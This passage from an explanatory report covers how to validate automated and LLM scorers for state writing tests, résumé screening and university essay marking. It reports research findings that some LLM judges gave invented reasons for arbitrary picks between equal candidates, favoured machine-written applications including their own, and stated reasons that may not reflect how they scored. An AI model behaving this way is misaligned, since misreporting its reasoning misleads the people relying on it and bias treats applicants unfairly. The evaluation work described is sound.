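People had given 42% of the scores that were raised, even though they score only about a quarter of responses, so a human score was roughly twice as likely to be raised as an engine score. This counts against treating successful requests as proof that the engine is at fault. It doesn't show that the engine is more accurate than people, because people get many of the borderline responses and districts may have challenged the two kinds of score at different rates.

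The state prefers a much smaller number, which San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports: scores changed on under 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. This isn't an estimate of the error rate either, because nobody rescored most of the other answers. To estimate the error rate, the state would need to have several people score a random sample of all responses, including the automatic zeros, and count the scores that were too high as well as too low.

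Texas raised another set of scores in September 2026, this time for very short typed answers, which the engine does not score. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after the agency's annual review of these answers. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) gives the agency's example of accepting "ferst" for "first". Only 1.7% of the exams gained points, but nine schools and five districts got a higher letter grade. One district of nearly 15,000 students rose from 79 to 80, which moved it from a C to a B. A strict answer key takes a point from every pupil who makes the same spelling mistake, which makes it a simple example of shared bias.

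### Who notices a wrong score

The agency's own staff found the problem with the short answers through their yearly review of unusual responses to those questions, but in Massachusetts a teacher found the error. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a teacher at a Lowell elementary school compared pupils' essays with their preliminary scores in July 2025. Two scores seemed to be off, by one and two points. A third essay had a zero, and the district's assistant superintendent thought it deserved six out of seven. The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and found about 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays, which the state blamed on a temporary technical problem. The state said one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

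In Massachusetts, people also scored 10% of the essays to check the machine. If those 75,000 essays were chosen at random, they would have included about 140 of the wrong scores. But people and machines often differ by a point or so, and 140 errors would be easy to miss among thousands of ordinary disagreements. The state's average would have helped even less, because if the faulty scores were three points too low, they reduced it by less than 0.006 points. The Lowell teacher had an advantage over both checks, knowing the pupils well enough to see that a zero made no sense.

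Massachusetts says that its scorer works from example essays that people have scored. The scorer could be either an engine trained on those essays or a language model that receives them in its prompt, so we can't tell which kind of scorer failed.

Teachers are much more likely to report scores that are too low than scores that are too high, so complaints can reveal false rejects but leave most false accepts undiscovered. When a strong writer gets a zero, the error is easy to notice and her school has a reason to complain. A weak writer who is wrongly passed may miss out on extra teaching, but the school has little reason to report the error because it helps the school's rating, and Texas would not lower the score anyway.

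New Jersey gradually removed a check that could catch errors in both directions. From about 2016, a person and a machine each scored every essay, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. Later the state relied increasingly on the machine alone. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports plans to have a machine score most of the writing on new tests in spring 2026, including the high school exit exam. A machine had already been the only scorer of about 90% of essays the year before, so the change was smaller than the headline implies. The new contract assumes that people will score about 25% of responses, so their share may have increased.

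Cambium, which supplies the scoring engine in Texas, also supplies New Jersey's. State officials say that it is not generative AI and that it learns from human scores on the previous autumn's practice tests. Students may try less hard, or write differently, when a test doesn't count, so good agreement with human scores on practice answers would not show that the engine scores the exit exam equally well. The essays are still used in much the same ways, but they were once scored by a person paired with a machine and are now scored by a machine with occasional human readers, and evidence that the pair worked well doesn't show that the machine works well alone.

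Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment is comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of the writing, as long as people back them up. The president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union wants a person to reread the work of any student who fails. That would protect students whom the machine wrongly fails, even if their families don't know they can ask for a reread. Julie Borst, who runs a parents' campaign in the state, says many parents have "no idea" that machines score these tests. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the surge in requests there to superintendents and the press spreading the word that districts could ask for a human reader.

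## Language-model judges that screen job applicants

A school can check an essay score by having someone reread the essay. Rereading a job application only partly checks a screening score, because the score is a prediction about work the applicant hasn't done yet. If an LLM judge ranks 200 applications for a customer-support team and the employer interviews only the top 20, the employer is assuming that people ranked higher would do the job better.

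In Kane's chain of inferences, validity therefore depends mostly on extrapolation, the step from scores to performance on the job. The judge may read every CV correctly and rank the applicants exactly by the criteria in the job advert, but the ranking is little use if the experience and certificates listed there have nothing to do with calming an angry customer.

To test the claim, the employer could keep the judge's scores, hire people and measure their job performance after a year, for example by errors, length of stay or ratings from supervisors who don't know the scores. If the judge is any good, people with higher scores should do better at the job. But the employer can make this comparison only among the people it hired.

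### What the people hired can't show

Suppose a judge scores ten applicants from 1 to 10, and suppose we could know how each would perform:

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance if hired | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Scores and performance correlate at .90 across all ten applicants. The employer hires the four with the highest scores, so it observes only their performance ratings, which are 9, 7, 10 and 8. Among those four, the correlation is zero. A validation study of the hires would suggest that the judge is worthless, although it picked the best four people in the pool.

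The people an employer hires differ less from one another than the applicants did, which usually weakens any correlation with performance. This problem is called range restriction. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* distinguishes direct restriction, where the employer selects on the score itself, from indirect restriction, where it selects on something related to the score, such as an interview. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it orders the people who passed.

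If the employer selected on the score alone, a standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

corrected correlation = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

In the formula, r is the correlation between scores and performance among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. Suppose the correlation among all applicants is .50, scores and performance follow bell curves, and the employer hires the top-scoring fifth. The correlation among those hired falls to about .26. U is 2.14, and the formula corrects the .26 back to .50.

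The formula assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among applicants who weren't hired as among those who were, which data on employees can't confirm. It also depends heavily on U. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that if the scores of people hired vary half as much as applicants' scores, the correction roughly doubles the correlation, yet few of the original studies reported the figures needed to calculate U.

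Personnel psychologists seem to have overdone such corrections for decades. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found systematic overcorrection in earlier summaries of the research. They conclude that selection procedures are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. An employer with an LLM judge has a score for every applicant, so it doesn't need to guess U, but it still has to account for the recruiter, who chooses among the top 20 on other grounds.

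No statistical correction can show which rejected applicants would have done well. If a judge underrates people who write unidiomatic English, most of them are never hired, so the employer has no performance ratings that could reveal the mistake. The employer could hire some low scorers at random to find out, but few employers would want to. It could more easily assign applicants at random to the judge or to its usual recruiters, have each fill the same number of posts, and compare the two groups of employees a year later. That would show which method chose better staff without any data on the people rejected, but not whether the judge was right to reject a particular applicant.

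### Résumé pairs with a known answer

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés for which the right verdict was known, so they didn't have to wait for performance data. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and had language models list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They removed one to three of these to create a weaker candidate, and added one to three preferred qualifications to create a stronger one. For pairs of equally qualified candidates, they had a model reword the résumé without changing its qualifications, and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association.

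The judge could choose either candidate or abstain. Castleman and colleagues used two measures:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the judge chose the better candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the judge abstained ÷ all equal pairs

The first name is a little misleading, because the test includes no outcome such as job performance.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs on average. The table gives results for seven of the nine models, grouped by how many qualifications separated the candidates. Where there are two figures, the first is for résumés written by Claude and the second for those written by Gemini.

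| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Share of errors that chose the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .87, .93 | .97, .99 | .99 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | .83, .90 | .93, .98 | .98, .99 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .82, .88 | .94, .96 | .98 | 6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | .66, .73 | .84, .93 | .91, .95 | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | .50, .59 | .74, .90 | .86, .97 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .44, .50 | .66, .77 | .76, .88 | 6% |
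| Llama 3.1 8B | .64, .67 | .74, .77 | .73, .81 | 65% |

Most models rarely chose the weaker candidate. Their usual error was to abstain when one candidate was clearly better. If the employer sends these cases to a recruiter, the error takes up time but harms nobody. The error matters more if the software must produce a ranking and cannot abstain.

The second measure is also hard to interpret alone, because a program that always abstained would score 100%. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly abstained on 96% of equal pairs, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4 (95%), but it also abstained on many unequal pairs. GPT-4o mini abstained on only 72% of the equal pairs and Gemma 3 12B on only 37%, so they often chose one of two people with the same qualifications. Some models produced false reasons for such choices, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

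These arbitrary choices favoured some groups over others. When an award or membership stated the candidate's race and gender, models picked White men over an equally qualified rival 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups tested. When the researchers made the models choose, women and Black candidates won more often than men and White candidates. The gaps were negligible for GPT-5, and for a German-speaking sales job they were smaller or reversed. Earlier studies had found bias against minority groups, and Castleman and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training meant to remove that bias has overcorrected. When one candidate was better qualified, the models made errors in favour of each group at similar rates.

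The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones generally did better, so current ones would probably score higher. Even a perfect score would leave most of the employer's assumption untested. For example, one applicant might have five years in customer support and no degree, while another has two years, a degree and fluent Spanish. Neither has everything the other has, so the test has no right answer for them. Most pairs in a real pool are probably like this. The test also counts whatever the job advert asks for as relevant, so if the advert asks for a degree that the work doesn't need, a judge must favour graduates to pass.

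Real résumés are also messier than constructed ones. When the researchers adapted anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. An employer can therefore use the test to reject a judge, but still needs evidence about performance before relying on one that passes.

### Judges that prefer machine-written applications

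A judge's decision may also depend on who or what wrote the application. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before language models were widely used. They had several models write a new version of the short summary at the top of each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and picked the one it judged stronger.

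After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67 to 82% for the five larger commercial and open models. This figure is the difference between two probabilities, so a model at 82% would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

The models may be partly right to prefer their own summaries, since those summaries may be clearer. Xu and colleagues therefore had people compare a sample of the summaries, and found that the models tended to choose their own even where people preferred the human version. The sample was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each comparison.

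A general preference for polished machine prose could explain most of the models' bias against human writers, so "self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of the effect. When models chose between their own summaries and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16% after adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. None of the three models tested had a statistically significant self-preference in these comparisons when measured against human judgements of quality.

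In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, candidates whose summary came from the judging model were 23 to 60% more likely to get an interview than the same candidates with a human-written summary. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced the bias further, to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also have halved the bias. An employer would need to check that the small models do more than add noise, because noise would also make the vote worse at finding good applicants.

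Xu and colleagues showed their judges only the summaries, whereas a real screener usually has the whole CV. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested how much this matters. They had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine models then scored every candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. They ran each evaluation four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

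When the judges saw only the letter, their scores clearly depended on which model wrote it. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage of any writing model fell to 0.12 points. For comparison, on the CV alone, the judges scored strong candidates about 2.25 points higher than moderate ones.

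The likely reason is that a judge with only a letter has to infer the candidate's quality from the writing. Judges who saw only the letter gave the most credit to letters that closely matched the job advert, a match that any writing model can produce for any candidate. When the judges also had the CV, which gives more direct evidence of experience and training, a letter's similarity to the CV counted as much as its similarity to the advert. GPT-4o mini's letters matched the adverts more closely than any other model's, and their advantage fell from 0.44 points to slightly below zero. The judges also agreed less about which model had written the best letter for a candidate, with the rank correlation falling from .63 to .27, but they agreed about the candidates themselves as strongly as before (.91 to .92).

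Even small differences in score can change a shortlist when many candidates score similarly. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by the judge's score for the CV alone and called the top 25 strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters written by one model and the rest letters written by another. When everyone used the same writing model, about two of the 25 strong candidates dropped out of the top half. In the worst pairing, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the strong candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the rest, about 1.8 more dropped out.

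This worst case is quite artificial, because in a real pool strong and weak applicants would use a mixture of tools. The same judge also decided who was "strong" from the CVs, so the result shows that the letter changed the ranking, but not that the company lost its best future employees. Pagan and colleagues worry most about applicants who can't pay for a commercial model, though many of these applicants could use a free chatbot instead of a small model on their laptop.

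The employer's choice of judge also matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most affected by who wrote the letter when given only the letter, but adding the CV made it the least affected. For DeepSeek V3.2, adding the CV made the effect larger. An employer therefore can't assume that giving its judge more information will remove the bias.

### What a tailored letter used to show

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can be informative because it is costly. Suppose a tailored application letter raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $3. An able programmer quickly sees what the job needs and can write the letter with $2 worth of effort, while a weaker programmer would need $5 worth. Only the able programmer has reason to write one, so the letter is evidence of ability even if its content is unremarkable. If a language model reduces the cost to a few cents for both,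 both send tailored letters and the employer can no longer tell them apart from their letters.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 18, how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

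Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because, among the workers they hired, each extra point for tailoring was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent a minute and a half on the average application, and those who spent longer generally wrote more tailored proposals and did better work.

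By 2024, the link between tailoring and five-star work had disappeared. The later sample was smaller (1,659 hires, compared with 8,185) but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The time a worker spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, so workers still differed in diligence or ability, but their proposals no longer showed those differences. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones came from people who had spent less time.

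These results come only from workers who got the job, so range restriction affects them too. Galdin and Silbert argue that this restriction would make the earlier link look weaker than it was, which strengthens their case. They also estimate that without informative proposals, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These best-known figures need more caution because they come from a simulation in which written proposals carry no information, rather than from observed hiring on the platform.

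Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the platform's writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Experienced employers reacted more than others. Employers also put more weight on workers' records on the platform, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed. That counts against expecting a sudden collapse, but their data end only five months after the tool appeared, and a stable completion rate could hide changes in who got the work.

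The employers in both studies were people, who noticed within months that tailored letters had lost their value. An LLM judge might not adjust as they did. When the judges in Pagan and colleagues' study saw only the letter, they gave the most credit for similarity to the job advert, which is close to the quality that stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com. An employer that validated a judge on letters from 2021 would have strong evidence that its scores predicted good work then, but they may no longer do so.

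### Experiments with real applicants

Employers can respond to uninformative letters by collecting better information. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and rates their skills. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score, or to one who also saw the AI's report. Hiring managers who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of the others.

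A second experiment put the AI interview into a normal hiring process with 34,493 applicants and found a difference of 20 percentage points in the same direction. Both estimates are imprecise because few candidates reached the final interview. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and from about −3 to 43 in the second.

The report probably helped because the interview tested skills that applicants only claim on a résumé. About 21% of applicants who completed the AI interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who watched 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of such classifications. This is a serious problem for judges that read only résumés, even if they judge all of Castleman and colleagues' pairs correctly.

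The AI report was most useful for junior applicants, who have short track records. Aka and colleagues used data from earlier recruitment to build a statistical model that predicted who would pass the final interview. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, the model ranked them correctly 62% of the time without the report and 79% with it. For more senior jobs, the figure rose from 78% to 86%.

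These results are encouraging for AI-assisted screening, but the outcome measured is another interview. If fluent talkers score higher with both the AI and the hiring manager, the two assessments will agree whether or not fluency matters in the job. Aka and colleagues did not observe anyone's work after hiring. Two of them work for the company that sells the interview.

The interview also changed who remained in the pool, since about 75% of those invited never completed it. Aka and colleagues suggest that those who did were mostly more motivated to find a job. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview but failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn five months later, compared with 16% of those who did not complete it. But Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Avery and others with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded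 interview that an AI would evaluate cut the share who continued by about 53%, and it especially put off women and the most qualified applicants. A validation study of the remaining applicants would not detect this loss.

The largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), randomly assigned applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The roughly 70,000 applicants were all seeking entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days (Chicago Booth, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*).

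Applicants interviewed by AI received more offers, and Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. An employer can always hire more people by lowering its standards, but that should have pulled average productivity down, so human interviewers had probably been missing some suitable people. The AI interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of them and that recruiters needed roughly twice as long to review the results.

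This is good evidence for AI interviewers, but it is of little use for evaluating LLM judges, because people assessed every interview and made every hiring decision. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) also distinguish between helping a recruiter and making a valid hiring decision. None of the 40 works on AI recruitment that they analysed in detail established that an AI system could safely make the final decision.

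Some older evidence connects algorithms' scores to what happened after hiring. Aka and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hoffman and others, in which managers who overrode job-test scores hired employees who left sooner. They also cite a 2020 study by Cowgill, in which a machine-learning program selected better from résumés than human reviewers did and chose more candidates with unusual backgrounds for interviews. Neither program was a prompted language model, but the studies are a reminder that human recruiters, who are often the alternative, are flawed too.

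None of the experiments with language models let an LLM judge reject applicants by itself and then followed the people it chose through a year of work. Thirty days is long enough to see who quits a call centre right away, but too short to see who becomes good at the job or earns a promotion. Even less is known about the people turned away. Aka and colleagues could see on LinkedIn whether some of them had found work elsewhere, but not whether they would have done the original job better than the people hired.

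## What evidence to require before a score decides anything

An employer that wants an LLM judge to reject applicants, or a university that wants one to fail students, has to gather evidence about its own use of the judge rather than rely on published experiments. The most detailed guide is a table by Casabianca and colleagues at ETS, which lists the evidence required for human raters, older scoring engines and prompted language models.

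### The ETS table

The table follows the five types of validity evidence in the *Standards* and adds fairness. In shortened form:

| Type of evidence | What any scorer needs | What a prompted language model needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | A rubric that matches the construct; consistent scores that agree with good human ratings | Reasons for choosing the model; a record of prompts, examples and fine-tuning; tests of stability over time |
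| Relations to other variables | Sensible correlations with other tests and outcomes | Nothing extra |
| Response processes | Experts' checks that work at each score level got its score for good reasons | Experts' checks of the reasoning that the model states |
| Test content | Experts' review of the question and rubric | Nothing extra, but experts can't inspect features and weights as they can with e-rater |
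| Consequences | Studies of intended and unintended effects, comparing machine with human scoring | Nothing extra |
| Fairness | Comparisons of human and machine scores by group | Reports on the model's training data and its results on bias tests |

Specialists chose e-rater's features for scoring essays, but a general-purpose model comes with no such choices, so Casabianca and colleagues want a university that prompts one to try several models and justify its selection in writing. A high place in public rankings isn't enough. Corsi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agreed best with human markers at Cambridge, but at Manchester Metropolitan it was the weakest of the three models they tested on rank correlation and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

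The record of prompts matters because a prompt can change what the score measures. When Casabianca and colleagues tested GPT-4, they gave it the rubric but also told it to give a zero to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. Readers who can see the prompt can question whether that instruction belongs in a test of writing.

Stability over time is a new problem because companies update and withdraw their models. GPT-4 did not always give the same response the same score, even with its randomness set to the minimum. Casabianca and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of student responses in each marking period. Because the responses are fixed, a rise in their average score must come from a change in the model.

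Experts can also compare a model's reasons for a score with their own notes on the same essay. Good reasons are weak evidence that the score is valid, because a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced the score. Bad reasons are more informative because they can show that the model misread the essay, as when it praises a source that the student never cited.

### The trial of GPT-4

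Casabianca and colleagues filled in their table for GPT-4, a model from 2023, using 1,581 responses from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for prospective teachers. GPT-4 received the question, the rubric and the response, but no scored examples.

| Test | QWK, GPT-4 and human | QWK, e-rater and human |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | .76 | .88 |
| Praxis Core | .67 | .84 |
| TOEFL | .55 | .60 |

GPT-4 typically scored weak GRE and Praxis Core essays a point too high and the best ones a point too low. Experts found the reasons it gave accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed.

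In one result that favoured GPT-4, its scores on 123 TOEFL essays correlated at .79 with the second of two human ratings, while the human ratings correlated with each other at only .70. Averaging GPT-4's scores with e-rater's raised the correlation with the second rating to .84. Casabianca and colleagues warn that these correlations don't show that the scores agree for appropriate reasons.

Many rows of their table were empty because they had not tested GPT-4 at different times, compared its scores with those from other parts of the exams, or studied any effects, and they had too few essays to compare groups. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify reporting GPT-4's scores unless a testing programme combined them with scores from e-rater or a person. A current model would probably agree more closely with human raters, but somebody would still have to do the missing studies.

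### What agreement leaves open

In the working paper for Ofqual, which does not accept AI as a sole marker, Williamson explains why agreement with human marks is not enough. The paper uses another Williamson's distinction between four purposes. A machine's marks may be meant to predict human marks, to complement them by covering what people judge poorly, to replicate them with all their faults, or to improve on them. A university that has only agreement figures can show only that the marks predict human marks, which a word count can also do. It would need further evidence to rule out that the judge had based a mark on only the first half of an essay.

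A disagreement between two historians usually comes from a quirk of one of them, but a disagreement between a historian and a language-model judge may also come from an error that the judge makes on every essay. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) gives a small example, with 20 handwritten university exams. The AI's total marks had a correlation of .97 with a human marker's, but were 0.68 marks higher on average. A bonus given to every student doesn't affect the correlation, but it can change the results of students near a grade boundary.

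An automated marker that agrees well with human markers on one exam may not do so on another. Williamson cites Schneider and others, who recommend checking the marker on every new exam, even after thorough testing during development. People then have to mark some answers to each new question, which Schneider and others admit is a "major hurdle". England's exam boards seldom reuse questions, so these checks would remove much of the saving from automated marking.

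Ferrara and Qunbar, also cited by Williamson, propose a more lenient rule for opaque scorers. They would accept a scoring engine if experts could explain a significant part of its features, those features were relevant to the construct, and its scores were at least as accurate as human ones. An engine that uses a neural network to measure a few recognisable qualities might pass. A prompted model has no list of features to explain, so it needs tests that rely only on its inputs and outputs.

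### Edits that should and should not change a mark

One test is to edit essays and have the judge mark both versions. A tester needs both harmful edits, such as adding an invented treaty, and harmless ones, such as correcting unidiomatic phrasing. This is because a program that gives every essay 62 will pass any test of only harmless edits, and a program that picks marks at random will change its mark after nearly every harmful edit.

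Chen and colleagues found that their seven judges missed most of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. The researchers relied on people to decide which edits those were, since a model might have shared the judges' blind spots. One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three people then compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and said whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. Judges from a third family gave their verdicts after that.

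The annotators accepted only 96 of 190 edits that had seemed harmless. Some early padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something. Even after the researchers removed such phrases, the annotators couldn't agree on whether explaining a term changed what a sentence claimed. A department that pads essays to test its judge should therefore have historians confirm that the padding doesn't change what the essays claim.

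The best judge noticed 56% of all the harmful edits. As a group, the judges noticed 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "most", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". An average across edit types can therefore hide the weakness that matters most in history, where students often need to say how certain a cause is.

Two studies of AI reviewers for research papers suggest further precautions. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators found that 90.2% of the edits meant to damage a paper's reasoning did so. Without that check, the researchers could have faulted an AI reviewer for ignoring edits that did no damage. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) uses an equivalence test for edits that should make no difference. The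 test checks whether the average change in scores lies within a margin that the researchers chose beforehand. Simply failing to find a change doesn't prove that there was none, since the sample may have been too small. Harmful edits barely affected the AI reviewer's scores either. Damage to a paper's soundness lowered its soundness score by less than 0.01 on a four-point scale.

The number of essays needed depends on the desired precision. Walsh and Ivan ran simulations before their padding experiments and found that 500 answers would be enough to estimate an average change to within about a tenth of a standard deviation.

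### Comparing scores with later outcomes

Edits can show what a judge responds to, but not whether its scores predict anything that matters. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested this for ratings of teaching. They gave 16 language models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons from four American school districts. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. Other researchers had estimated how much more or less each teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances predicted.

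Hardy and Kim took every pair of lessons and checked whether a model put them in the same order as the experts did, and in the same order as the pupils' learning. Ignoring ties, their measure is:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. A negative τ means the model tended to rank lessons higher when the teacher's pupils learned less.

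The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not track learning better, and their ratings were often more negatively related to it. Combining models often made the results worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only the ratings on which all the models agreed. A school district that validated a model against expert ratings alone could have chosen one that favoured less effective teachers.

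The study has weaknesses. Some of the models, such as GPT-3.5, are well out of date. The models read part of a transcript while the experts watched the lesson, and a whole year's learning is a noisy measure of one lesson. That noise would push τ towards zero, though, so it doesn't easily explain negative values. Hardy and Kim found that the choice of model accounted for only 4.8% of the variation in error and the choice of prompt for 1.0%, and they doubt that better prompts would help. Their doubt is less convincing, because the errors include noise in the learning measure that no prompt could remove.

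A university that uses a language model to mark history essays should check how well the model's marks predict the marks historians independently give the same students' later work, such as dissertations. It should also check whether historians' marks on the original essays would have predicted those later marks better.

### Comparing students who deserve the same mark

A fair judge gives the same mark, on average, to students from different groups whose essays are equally good. The usual check compares each group's average machine mark with its average human mark, but this comparison can mislead if the judge's marks span a narrower range than the human marks.

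Suppose second-language students deserve an average of 60 and other students an average of 68, and the judge halves every distance from 64. It treats equally good essays alike, but the group averages become 62 and 66, so it appears to favour second-language students by 2 marks and penalise the others by 2. Suppose it also deducts 2 marks from each second-language student for unidiomatic phrasing. Their average falls to the 60 they deserve, so the usual check shows no error in their marks, even though each of them gets 2 marks less than a classmate in the other group with an equally good essay.

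Williamson describes a better method by Johnson and others, which compares students with the same true score. Matching students on one historian's mark is not good enough, because that mark contains error. If the reliability of human marks is 0.8 within each group, second-language essays that a historian marked at 64 deserve 63.2 on average, and other students' essays with the same mark deserve 64.8. A perfect judge would therefore seem 1.6 marks harsher on second-language students. Double-marking allows a correction for human error, as in PRMSE.

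These checks are especially important for language models, which can infer a lot about a writer. Williamson reports that Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score essays and predict each writer's race or ethnicity. The gap between its scores and human scores varied with the predicted group, but Johnson and Zhang could not tell which features of the essays caused this.

### A complete argument for one essay

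Suppose several universities set a joint history exam in which 12,000 students each write one essay. Marks average 64 with a standard deviation of 8, and anyone below 60 fails and must retake the course. The universities want an LLM judge to mark the essays. They could defend thresholds other than the ones below, but they need a reason for each threshold and should set it before they see the results.

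| Claim | Evidence | Threshold and reason | Finding that stops the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark reflects historical argument | 500 essays with harmless edits and 500 with harmful ones, all confirmed by historians | Harmless edits move the average by less than 0.5 marks, since a shift of 0.5 would change about 270 results. The judge penalises harmful edits as often as a second historian does, since it replaces one | Padding raises marks, or invented evidence usually costs nothing |
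| Another run would give the same result | Five runs on 1,000 essays | At most 1% of results change, since no student should fail by the luck of a run | More than 1% change, even after averaging several runs |
| Another question would give the same result | A second essay from 500 students | No more reversals than when historians mark both essays, since some of the luck lies in the question | More reversals with the judge, or too many with either marker for one essay to decide |
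| Results near the pass mark are right | 460 borderline essays, each marked by two historians | Clear errors on at most 5%, roughly the rate for a third historian | More than 23 clear errors |
| Equally good essays get equal marks | Double-marked essays from each group | A gap below 0.5 marks at the same true score, since a larger one would change too many results | A larger gap, or a clearly higher error rate in one group |
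| The mark predicts later work | Historians' marks for the next year's essays | The judge predicts them as well as historians' exam marks do, since the universities would otherwise lose information | A clearly weaker link than for historians |
| Retaking the course helps those who fail | Random assignment of borderline students to retake or continue | Enough improvement to justify the delay, since a retake costs students time and money | Students who retake do no better |

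The universities should stop if any row fails. The last row is about the retake rule, so it would matter just as much if historians did all the marking.

### How many essays to double-mark

Historians often disagree about an essay that deserves about 60, so a judge that differs from one of them may not be wrong. The universities therefore count only clear errors, in which the judge passes an essay that both historians put at 57 or below, or fails one that both put at 63 or above. If a historian's marks typically miss what an essay deserves by 3 to 3.5 marks, a third historian would make a clear error on roughly 5% of the essays that historian marked between 55 and 65. The threshold in the table is based on this estimate.

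The number of essays needed to estimate an error rate is:

number of essays = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

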